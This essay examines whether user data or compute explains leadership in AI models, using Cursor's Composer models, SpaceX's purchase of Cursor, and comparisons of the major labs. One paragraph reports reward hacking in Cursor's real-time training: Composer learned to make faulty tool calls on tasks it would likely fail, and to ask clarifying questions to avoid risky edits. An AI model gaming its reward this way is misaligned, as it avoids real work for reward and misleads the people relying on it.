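
| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

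A small company came close to the frontier in programming by building Composer 2 on a free model, Kimi. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi on the company's own test but only nine points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. Even the nine-point gain may be too high, because Moonshot, using its own setup, reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's.

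Cursor argues that its own test, CursorBench, is more realistic than the SWE-bench tests. Its typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten on SWE-bench, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. But CursorBench is also the test most similar to the tasks used to train Composer 2. A company's knowledge of its customers seems to help most with the work those customers do. Evans made a similar point about Google's data and turbines.

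Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi model and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's original tests pass. These tasks require real code but no customer records. Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The Decoder reports that a CursorBench task cost less than a dollar with Composer 2.5 and up to eleven dollars with competing models.

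### Why Cursor sold itself

Cursor had customers, records and a method that worked, but it said it was "bottlenecked by compute". Its CursorBench scores had risen with each increase in training. Composer 1 scored 38.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 with more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and Composer 2 scored 61.3 after extra pretraining. In April 2026 Cursor partnered with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and the two began training a larger model from scratch with ten times the compute.

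SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, and Cursor (2026) told customers that the deal gave it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. By the end of November, the product had been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor even though Cursor was short of chips, so the sale was not clearly a win for compute. The price covered Cursor's fast-growing business and staff as well as its data. SpaceX already had an enormous number of chips, but its earlier Grok models had probably performed poorly for the compute used to train them. The two companies trained Grok 4.5, released in July, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how programmers and AI agents work on code together, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. In August, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol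 on Artificial Analysis' main index and just behind Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

Cursor's data, researchers and training methods reached SpaceX at about the same time, so the improvement in Grok can't show how much the data contributed. It does suggest that each company lacked something the other had.

### Companies that already had billions of users

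If large collections of user data produced the best general-purpose models, Google and Meta should have led from the start, because OpenAI and Anthropic began without a large consumer business. The table shows each developer's standing in its latest available comparison from the second half of 2026.

| Developer | Consumer business before its AI models | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | First on Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis' indexes in November |
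| OpenAI | None | Roughly tied with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, second on Artificial Analysis' |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Android | Third on Artificial Analysis' index in November |
| SpaceXAI | X (formerly Twitter) | Behind Claude Fable 5.1 on five of eight tests in September |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Competitive on price in August, behind the leaders on ability |
| Apple | iPhone and other devices | Announced in January that its next models would be based on Google's Gemini |

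The gaps between leading firms can be small, and their order depends on the test. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes (Stanford HAI, 2026). Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. xAI was second, so it looked much stronger on Arena than in the table.

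Social media posts have probably helped little because they contain relatively little code, mathematics or office work, the areas where developers now compete. Owning posts may not matter much even for understanding them. Li and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could identify investors' mood about particular shares in 996 tweets. It scored 72.1 out of 100, and a small model trained for tweets scored 72.0. OpenAI did not own Twitter, though GPT-4 may have learned from tweets that other people had copied or quoted.

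Meta trained its first LLaMA models only on publicly available text, so posts on its own platforms played no part in its early success. Its later launch of Llama 4 was disappointing. Axios credits the recovery of Meta and Musk's companies to billions of dollars spent on talent, infrastructure and acquisitions. Meta, for example, invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive to run its AI work. However, a Meta employee told Axios in August that the company felt behind the frontier laboratories.

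Meta's consumer data did not clearly give it a price advantage either. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared how much models cost per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 and Grok 4.5 cost $0.31. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, and its developer, Zhipu AI, has no social network and far less compute than Meta. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the cheapest of the four at $0.21.

Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on a large collection of SpaceX's own data. On the tests that Cursor published, Grok 4.7 beat Claude Fable 5.1 at electrical engineering (64.0% to 56.4%), legal work and one of the software tests, but trailed it on the other five. SpaceX's engineering records may have helped with electrical engineering, but Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model than Grok 4.6, which may explain the entire lead.

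### Google's data and Google's chips

Google is harder to judge because it has both more consumer data than its rivals and its own AI chips. The antitrust court could not find that search data gave Google an advantage in generative AI like the one it had in search. Google leads in video generation, where YouTube's data may help, but needed the Mechanize deal to try to catch up in programming.

Google's chips cannot fully explain its position either, because Google rents them to Anthropic, which ranks above it. But owning chips probably makes it easier to recover from mistakes. In August, Axios described setbacks with Gemini and the departure of leading researchers, including Google's chief scientist. By November, Google had released four models in seven weeks, one of which had briefly ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index while available only to selected users. A startup that had lost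 its chief scientist and disappointed its customers might not have been able to pay for four more models.

Artificial Analysis also found that the fourth model, Gemini 4 Neon, matched the best coding agents at about half the cost per task. Making its own chips may let Google charge less, but Google can also afford to sell at a low margin, and Neon may be a more efficient model. We can't tell from the prices alone which of these explains the lower cost.

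### Do the leaders' own users improve their models?

People who think data decides the outcome can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic now have their own data feedback loop, which uses records of conversations and programming sessions instead of search clicks.

Cursor has published some of the most direct evidence that such records improve a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor gives customers the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from their sessions. It converts their reactions, such as whether they keep the model's edits, into rewards and trains the model to earn more of them. If the new version passes a set of tests, it replaces the old one.

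Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With real-time training, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are real but small, and Cursor reported them itself. Its CursorBench scores rose far more when it scaled up training from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, although benchmark points and kept edits can't be compared directly. The gains from real-time training could add up if Cursor can repeat them several times a day, but the published figures don't show how long they continue.

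Users' reactions are also an imperfect reward. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make faulty tool calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. A company that collected more conversations without correcting such problems might make its model worse.

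The method favours companies that already have customers. It works best when people are reacting to the version of the model being trained, because a company can learn little about its own model's mistakes from reactions to a rival's answers. A competitor that bought Cursor's old records could still learn from them how programmers work, but it would need many users of its own to run the five-hour cycle. Simulation can partly make up for a lack of users, though Cursor's researchers say a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

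Having more users does not seem to determine which leading developer has the best models. Anthropic was little known to consumers in early 2026, yet its models have since matched or beaten OpenAI's. Its strength in programming may give it more useful records per user, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't, whereas someone who stops chatting may be satisfied or may have given up. Businesses have also been reluctant to let developers train on their records, so much of the most valuable usage data may never be available for training. Similarly, Tesla has far more supervised miles than Waymo has driverless ones, but supervised miles are less useful as training data.

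Leads in model capability have become shorter since developers began collecting conversations on a large scale. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If user data created a strong feedback loop, ChatGPT's enormous audience should have put OpenAI further ahead each year. However, developers now release models more often, which shortens everyone's lead, and several of them have large audiences, so the loop may be helping them all.
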